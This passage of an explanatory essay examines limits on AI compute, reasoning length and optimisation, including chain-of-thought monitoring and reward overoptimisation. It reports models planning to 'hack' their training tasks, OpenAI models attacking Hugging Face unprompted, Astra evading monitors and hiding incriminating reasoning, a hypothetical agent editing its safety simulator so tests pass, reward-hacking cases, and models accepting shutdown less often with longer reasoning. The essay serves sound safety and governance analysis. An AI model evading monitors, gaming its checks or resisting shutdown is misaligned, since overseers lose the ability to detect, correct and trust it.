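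*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports the opposite result. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, an agent succeeded in only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks because it used up its budget before it wrote anything. Doubling the limit raised the count to 32 of 62 and cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, since far fewer runs failed. In both experiments the agent kept reaching its limit, and only testing a second budget showed which limit mattered.

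Comparing different agents doesn't isolate the effect of a cap either. *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents on diagnosing and repairing faults in online services, found that token use did not predict success. OpenAI's Codex used the most tokens and did worse than Claude Code. But the two differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability either would lose with fewer tokens.

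Developers' effort settings make it easy to vary a single model's budget, but a label such as "high" doesn't specify how large that budget is. In InfoOrgBench, the high setting changed one model's average score by −1.0 points, with a margin of error from −3.0 to +0.7. The setting raised token use by only 12%, about a sixth of a doubling, which is too small an increase to show that the curve is flat. The margin of error allows a gain of four points per doubling, more than the average on FrontierMath.

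### A very large budget

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents worked on it, running a model not available to the public. The search took 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if every agent ran throughout. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

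The proof is the kind of result that critics of limits have in mind, and it took a budget that most caps would forbid. But one successful run doesn't show whether a smaller budget would have been enough. Suppose, to simplify, that the agents work independently and each has the same small chance of finding the proof. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, then at least one of 10,000 agents finds it 63% of the time, but with 1,000 agents this falls to 10%. If the chance is 1 in 100, then 1,000 agents almost always succeed, and a cap at that number would have made almost no difference. The success in September is compatible with both of these chances.

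A much smaller group of agents might have finished the proof, at least with a hint about which method to try. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the problem and may already have been close. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution followed a similar method to theirs. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted it after learning of their progress, which OpenAI denied.

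The curve should also include failures. Axios reports that OpenAI had set its model to work on the remaining Millennium problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one that day, so the same budget was evidently not enough to solve them all.

OpenAI had made a better measurement four months earlier, after one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Once it had verified the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computation and published the success rates. Repeated runs like these can show how much a cap would have lowered the chance of solving that problem, though developers rarely pay for them.

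### Why a fixed cap changes meaning

Better algorithms let a system do more with the same computation. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved that fast, after five years a system under a fixed cap could do what had previously taken nearly 100 times as much computation. To hold capability at the same level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap.

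A fixed cap on computation can give less protection over time and sacrifice more capability. If better algorithms helped equally at every budget, the capped system would improve each year but stay just as far behind the uncapped one. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets suggests that the gap may grow.

Limits on running time are even less stable. Alsakka made the chess search 6 to 12 times faster by having the chip evaluate many positions at once, while keeping the same network and almost the same playing strength. After that change, a cap of one second per move would have allowed several times as much search.

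### Caps on training and caps on a run

A developer can vary a cap on run-time compute from task to task, and can lift it for a test to measure how much capability it takes away. A cap on training compute affects everything the model does, and measuring its effect directly would require a larger model that may never be built. The best substitute is to train several smaller models and extrapolate. In the board game Hex, Jones predicted performance on larger boards from results on smaller ones, and the predictions became more accurate as the fit included more board sizes. But Jones cautions that such smooth trends may be specific to a game with simple rules.

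Training caps also miss whatever a model gains from extra computation when it runs. Many rules apply only to models trained above a threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since rescinded. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for how far extra computation at run time can make up for less training:

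effective training compute, in powers of ten = actual training compute, in powers of ten + 0.7 × increase at run time, in powers of ten

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual computation on a task, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, roughly 600 times as much. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so it would permit this model with approval, even though on some tasks the model might match one trained with far more computation than the ceiling allows. The factor of 0.7 is rough. Ord's sources support values from 0.5 to 1, and Jones's exchange rate in Hex works out to 0.85.

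Ord also explains why the loophole is narrower than the formula implies. Many methods stop improving long before they reach 10,000 times the computation, and the gains are largest on work with checkable answers. Few users could afford that much computation for more than a handful of important tasks. Counting run-time computation toward the threshold would close the loophole, but regulators would then have to monitor how people use a model as well as how developers build it.

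In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre tries to cover both with two limits, 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second. The total applies to each answer and counts every computation that could have changed it, including training, data preparation and the work of any other model involved. For the searchless chess network, it would include Stockfish's 8,864 days of computation. Developers would have to report systems above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. An international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety. Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk.

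Even these caps might not have stopped the Navier–Stokes run. By Aguirre's conversion, 10^20 FLOP per second is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, running that many for 88 hours would cost about $18 million. OpenAI said its bill was in the millions, so the run may well have stayed under the speed limit. Whether it would also have stayed under the cap on total computation depends mostly on how much computation OpenAI had used to train the model.

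## Deciding how long the system may reason

Developers check what their language models are doing by reading the reasoning the models write before they answer. A tighter reasoning budget can therefore reduce safety as well as capability.

### How developers enforce a budget

The easiest way to limit reasoning is to ask for less of it. A developer can state a limit in the prompt, or a user can pick an effort level, but the model may still write more or less than requested. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for reasoning of different lengths and found only a modest correlation between the requested and actual lengths.

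Software can enforce a limit exactly. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) describes a method called budget forcing, in which a program counts the reasoning tokens as the model writes them. When the count reaches the limit, the program inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the model has to give its best answer so far. If the model tries to finish too early, the program can also make it continue by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model was about to answer that "raspberry" has two r's, but after the added "Wait" it reread the word and counted three.

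Forcing the model to continue reasoning, by blocking its end marker and adding "Wait", raised its score on 30 problems from a 2024 US school mathematics competition from 15 correct answers (50%) to 17 (57%). On 198 PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%. These small gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

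Developers can also train a model to write less. One method cuts off every answer during training at a fixed length, so the model gets no reward if it hasn't reached its answer by then. Another rewards short correct answers more than long correct answers to the same problem. A model trained for brevity may write differently from the first word, whereas forced stopping changes nothing before the cut.

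### Where longer reasoning helps

To find how much a reasoning budget reduces a model's capability, a developer tests the same model at several settings, as with any compute cap. The results can differ greatly between kinds of task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these differences can be. The test, built at Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph or following an odd formatting rule. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

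When the researchers lowered the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On questions about images, it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning probably helps little on image questions because the model is reasoning about an image it has already misread.

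The strict score magnifies small changes in the error rate. If errors fell evenly across attempts, a drop from 97.5% to 55.1% would mean the model went from one wrong answer in about 630 to one in 27. This is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster on particular questions. Someone who asks a single question might not notice such a loss, but a company that runs the model thousands of times a day would.

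A little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. The smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash had a strict score of 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and the low setting captured 78% of that gain. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had failed, so their error rates would overstate those in ordinary use, but the comparison between settings is still fair.

### Where it makes answers worse

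Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and then asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was probability, and to about 80% when it was code. In its written reasoning, the model kept trying to use every piece of information in the prompt, which may explain the drop.

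OpenAI's o3 resisted most of these distractions but was misled by questions that resembled well-known puzzles. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the familiar birthday puzzle, but then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences improved o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

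Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predict grades best, but with longer reasoning several models gave more weight to sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Putting a few students' real grades in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models tended to test every possible arrangement and second-guess sound deductions in their longest attempts.

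The fifth kind of failure concerns safety. In a multiple-choice test about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers, falling to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's barely changed. Sonnet 4 was the only model to get steadily worse on this test, and most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy results. A model's stated preference is also weak evidence of what it would do.

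These results do not show that a tight budget generally improves answers. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to produce failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their most dramatic result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1, comes from sampling five answers to each question and comparing the shortest with the longest. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, in which case stopping it early would not have produced the right answer. When the researchers asked R1 to reason for different lengths, which is closer to what a budget does, it showed no such fall on that task.

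Newer models still make some of the same mistakes. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said. Yet in the models they discuss, more effort either improved reliability or left it about the same. They did not repeat Gema's tests, so longer reasoning may still worsen performance on prompts full of distractions.

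Training can remove at least some inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio question-answering models whose accuracy collapsed or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as good answers, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. A reasoning limit set to avoid inverse scaling in one model may therefore be tighter than the next model needs.

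### What a monitor loses

Developers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads it and flags signs of misbehaviour so that software can block an action or a person can investigate. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models exploiting a flaw in their training tasks have often written down the plan, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". The chain of thought is also useful after an accident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, says that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*).

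Korbak and colleagues say such evidence appears in the text because models need to write out intermediate results on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones, though training could remove that tendency. They warn that rewarding short reasoning might teach models to skip important steps.

Shorter text doesn't necessarily hide anything important, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A model doing long multiplication can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can supply that step. The paper's score is roughly the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each group right scores 0.81, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

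*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test three ways of training small models to reason briefly. In one experiment, the prompt revealed the user's opinions, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had adjusted its answer to suit them. Training cut the reasoning by up to 70%, but the score never fell by more than 0.08. The shortened reasoning still opened by describing the user's views.

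In the other experiment, the researchers added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. For most of the trained models, the monitor's score fell by 0.1 or less. But with a target of 512 tokens, the tightest they tried, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and for one it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. If the monitor made both kinds of error equally often, the share of influenced answers it missed for that model would have risen from about 7% to 21%. Another of the models appeared to ignore the misleading sentence in its reasoning for 40% of influenced answers, up from 6%, and presented a clinical argument for the wrong answer instead.

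No single token count preserved monitorability in every model. Olmo3-7B at the tightest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under a milder method, but it scored 0.49 on monitorability against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its usual length. Training for brevity also made most of the models less consistent, which makes a model harder to predict even if it writes clearly. On a diabetes task, one model gave its most common answer in 99.4% of repeated tries before this training and 83.5% after.

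These experiments used small models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to large agents. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier tests also found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is significantly less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", according to the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Letting Astra write as much as Sol would therefore not make it as easy to monitor.

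*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely than smaller ones, so size alone does not seem to be the explanation. But a more capable model may need to write fewer steps for a given task, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

Measuring monitorability also requires enough misbehaviour to detect. In one OpenAI test, Guan and colleagues traced an apparent fall in a model's monitorability during training to noise. By then the model hardly ever misbehaved in the way the test was designed to detect, so chance errors dominated the score. They no longer report a score for tests of this kind when fewer than 10% of the problems show a real effect.

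### Reasoning that nobody can read

A reasoning budget limits only how much reasoning a model writes out. The model also does some reasoning inside the network before it produces each token, and the network's design limits how much.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it writes something. To go further, it must write an intermediate result, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that each need the result of the last, and the stack can complete 50 per pass. The model needs 20 passes, so it must write at least 19 intermediate results before the answer. This limit does not apply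 to work the model can do in parallel.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent basic operations between one readable point and the next. Multiplying many pairs of numbers at once adds one step. Adding eight numbers adds three, because the network can add them in pairs, add the four sums in pairs, then add the two results.

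For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, their formula gives a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, and at the model's maximum length the limit is 11,662. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with about one twenty-seventh as many weights, has a limit of 4,490. A transformer's room for hidden reasoning therefore grows much more slowly than its size. These figures are upper bounds on how many steps the network could do in sequence, and they don't show whether it uses that room for anything worrying.

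Other designs leave far more room. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising a draft over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its serial depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can interpret the intermediate steps, but only 1.1 times if people can. The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more specific rule, based on whether a step is rooted in natural language.

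In a looped transformer, information passes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this technique in part of Astra, and that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent, not because its architecture changed. Several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

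A token budget does not restrict looping, so a regulator that limited only written reasoning would give developers a reason to move more of the work inside the network, where monitors can't read it. A cap on serial depth would prevent this, but it would also give up the computation that looping saves. Matching a looped model's performance could then take two to ten times as much computing power. If the user can pay for that, the cap need not reduce what the system can do. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit, though Gizmodo notes that the company did not explain how it would define that limit.

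### When the text misleads

Long, readable reasoning can still mislead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from serial depth, since a model has less need to write down a short plan than a long one, but some harmful actions take very little planning.

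OpenAI also found that, in a simulation of its staff's coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This suggests Astra behaves better, but if the flags depend partly on reading the models' reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less would also receive fewer.

Models can fail to mention what influenced their answers even when they haven't been told to hide it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested openly available models with misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning did acknowledge the hint, the final answer did not, so a monitor that read only final answers would have missed them.

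Companies that buy access to a model may be unable to read its full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave customers only summaries, and that some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Letting such a model reason for longer gives the developer more to monitor but adds little or nothing that the customer can monitor.

### Choosing a budget

For each type of task, a developer can run the model at several reasoning budgets to find the lowest at which accuracy stops improving and the lowest at which the monitor's success rate stops improving. The developer can then use the higher of the two, or consider only accuracy if nobody will monitor the reasoning. If accuracy starts to fall before the monitor has enough to read, the choice depends on how the value of the lost correct answers compares with the harm the monitor would prevent.

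The evidence suggests these places to start:

| Task | Starting budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting or locating things in images | Low | Extra reasoning rarely corrects a misread image |
| Mathematics and rule-following | High | Low effort made one leading model far less reliable |
| Simple questions in cluttered documents | Low, then test higher | Longer reasoning can draw in irrelevant details |
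| Predictions from data | Low, with real examples in the prompt | Examples largely prevented the shift to weaker clues |
| Actions that could do serious harm | At least the model's usual length | Heavily shortened reasoning can hide what influenced it |

For the last kind of task, a forced stop set well above the usual reasoning length is safer than training the model to be brief. The stop still ends runaway reasoning, but in ordinary runs it doesn't cut any of the reasoning the monitor uses as evidence.

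Developers should repeat the measurements whenever they change models. In Kelly and colleagues' test, low effort reduced GPT-6 Astra's strict score by only 2.5 points, but it reduced the score of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by at least 18 points.

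## Deciding how hard the system may optimise

Unlike AlphaGo, most AI systems optimise a proxy, and optimising it too hard can make the results worse. In those cases, limiting how hard the system optimises can improve its performance.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger n optimises harder, as does more training in reinforcement learning.

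### Why quality rises and then falls

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. The top-scoring answer of 1,000 is probably good, but probably also has a large positive error, because such errors raise the score. If quality and error follow bell curves of the same width, on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Random error like this wastes effort, but quality still rises with the score.

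Optimisation lowers quality only if the reward model is badly wrong about the answers that optimisation finds. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary answers. If the longer answer was usually better, it may learn to favour length, even in answers far longer than any in its training data. Mild optimisation then leads to fuller answers, but heavy optimisation leads to padding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores. Because of those scores, the language model kept apologising until its training collapsed.

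Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the large model's labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

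They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the model's answers before and after:

KL = sum over all answers a of π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original model gives answer a, and π(a) is the probability after optimisation. KL is therefore the average of the logarithm of π(a)/π₀(a) over the optimised model's answers. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and best-of-1,000 sampling comes to about 5.9 nats.

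Writing d for the square root of KL, and setting the original model's true quality at zero, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n formula, chosen from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher peaks and less damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, optimisation barely helped.

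The large reward model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when judging answers. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

### Which side of the peak the limit is on

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a system that would reach 16 nats if nobody limited it, the effect of a limit is:

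| Limit (nats) | True quality at the limit | Change compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | +0.40 |
| 6.25 (the peak) | 1.25 | +0.45 |
| 9 | 1.20 | +0.40 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0 |

Tightening the limit from 16 nats to 6.25 improves the answers. Tightening it further lowers their quality, though even a limit of 1 nat leaves the system no worse than it would be with no limit. A developer who judged the limits by the proxy score would get this wrong, because that score usually keeps rising up to 16 nats, so every limit would seem to reduce performance. Measuring a limit's effect on capability requires a test of quality that the system was not optimised for.

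### How far the pattern holds

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons.

Quality sometimes falls very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy score rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers to 141 of 320 questions had changed from correct to incorrect, and only 4 had changed the other way. Its answers had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

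With a better proxy, the damage may never occur. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator on two different proxies. When the proxy was a model of which images people prefer, an independent evaluator's score was still rising slowly after 200 training updates, although the variety of the images had more than halved. When the proxy was a predictor of beauty, its score rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while the scores from every other evaluator collapsed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an extreme case, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n sampling can't make the results worse.

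In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways quality can change as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and decline from the start. They state a theorem that quality has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods, which would let a developer stop looking after finding a peak. The theorem needs an extra condition, that true quality has at most one turning point as the proxy score rises. For example, suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 40th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of picking a good answer is then 41% with one sample, 50% with two, 20% with ten and nearly 100% with 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would get good answers only half as often as with 1,000 samples, so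 it is worth testing well past that peak.

More data about people's preferences allows harder optimisation, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-weight model in place of people. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL limit in nats. To make use of one more nat, a developer needs about 2.7 times as much data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would increase the gain by only about 40% if the formula held exactly. It fits their results well, although for the smallest reward model a plain log M fits almost equally well.

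In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument to far more capable systems. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not have done this. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fully maximising such a proxy does worse than acting at random unless the designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. They also prove that, for a suitable proxy, some intermediate amount of optimisation does better than either extreme, though a designer can't work out that amount from the proof. One of their main assumptions is that learning how good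 one outcome is gives no information about dissimilar outcomes, which is probably too pessimistic for systems that have learned a lot about human preferences.

### Breakthroughs and exploits

Dharna and colleagues argue that "the same optimization process drives both paradigm-shifting breakthroughs and pathological exploits". They collected 26 cases from AI research, including Move 37.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. In another experiment, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged which clips came closest to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between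 the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The third case is harder to classify because the result would have been a brilliant design for a different goal. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to build a circuit that produces a steady electrical rhythm. They left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but it was actually a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. It amplified signals from nearby computers, which looked steady during the two milliseconds of each test.

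The search found the radio in the same way it would have found a useful invention. The researchers wanted only the invention, but the score did not capture that. Weakening the search would have made both less likely, whereas testing the circuit for longer would have exposed the radio and still let a real oscillator pass. Similarly, the robotics researchers stopped the fake grasp by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A developer who can improve the score in this way should do so before limiting the search, but the fix works only for exploits that somebody has noticed.

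### Quantilizers

A designer who can't list the possible exploits can still limit how much optimisation raises their probability. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system with such a limit, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

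A quantilizer needs a base distribution from a trusted source, such as a skilled person, and a proxy to rank the actions in it. The designer picks a fraction q, and the system then:

1. ranks the possible actions from best to worst by the proxy;
2. goes down the list until the base probabilities of the actions add up to q;
3. picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

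With q = 1, the system imitates the trusted source. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser that considers only actions the source might take.

If P(a) is the base probability of an action, a quantilizer takes it with probability P(a)/q if it is in the top slice and zero if it is not. (If an action straddles the edge of the slice, only the part inside counts.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so

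expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted source.

This holds no matter how bad the proxy is. No other rule scores higher on the proxy while keeping every action's probability within the same factor of its base probability.

The drawback is that the same cap applies to good ideas. The table compares a brilliant move that the source would make once in 10,000 times (the figure for Move 37) with a disastrous action that it would take once in a million times. Each entry is the action's maximum probability under the rule, reached if the proxy ranks the action high enough.

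| q | Harm bound, as a multiple of the source's | Brilliant move | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

At q = 0.01, a quantilizer would make the brilliant move at most 1% of the time. To make the move certain, the designer must lower q to 1 in 10,000, and the guarantee then allows expected harm up to 10,000 times the source's. Lowering q can make rare disasters more likely by the same factor as rare brilliant moves, because the quantilizer distinguishes between them only by their proxy scores.

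The harm bound describes the worst case, in which the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest. A quantilizer causes as much harm on average as the trusted source if the proxy is unrelated to harm, and less if the proxy ranks disasters low. The loss of value may also be smaller than the table's figures, because a quantilizer that misses the brilliant move still picks one from the top 1%, which may be almost as good.

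Best-of-n sampling gives nearly the same guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, and it takes about 100 times the computation. Limiting n limits both the computation and how much extra harm the sampling can cause.

Both methods are harder to apply to an agent that acts over many steps. If the agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately at q = 0.01, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰ times as likely, which makes the guarantee worthless. The agent has to choose between complete plans instead, and it can't carry out 100 plans in the real world and undo 99 of them. It could compare written plans or simulated runs, if those are accurate enough. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one of its authors says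 that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Penalties for straying from a base model

In practice, developers more often use a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning they subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the model's KL divergence from a base model, usually an earlier version trained mainly to predict human text. Training then maximises

expected reward − b × KL

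where b sets the strength of the penalty. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(reward / b).

If b is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely, the one whose reward is 2 points higher becomes about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as the other. An answer the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero.

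A limit on KL restricts an average, so it protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL of 4.6 nats. A system limited only to the same KL could raise the probability of the brilliant move from 1 in 10,000 to about 57%, which critics of limits would welcome. But it could instead raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 0.01%.

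The penalty also didn't improve the trade-off in Gao's experiment. True quality at any given KL was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. A KL limit can also fail to detect the damage. The legal model's logged KL was only 0.007 when its accuracy had fallen to 33%. Training software often reports the average KL per token, so the total for a long answer may have been much larger.

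### The objection that an imitator rules out too little

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty may fail even if the people the base model learned to imitate would never do anything dangerous. The penalty keeps the system close to a prediction of what those people would do, and the prediction can be wrong. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the base model gives it a 1% chance. A system that matches the base model will take the action 1% of the time and incur no penalty, because its KL divergence from the base model is zero, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

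Such errors are most likely in new situations, where a careful predictor can't rule much out. Suppose something unprecedented happens, and the base model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the person responding by switching to some simple new behaviour and keeping to it. Making that switch adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the system's divergence from the base model. After the switch, the base model gives a high probability to the behaviour continuing, so each further step adds almost nothing.

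Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. After an unprecedented event that is simple to describe, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with a small total KL divergence. The bound doesn't depend on how long the system acts. Training the predictor on more human behaviour helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

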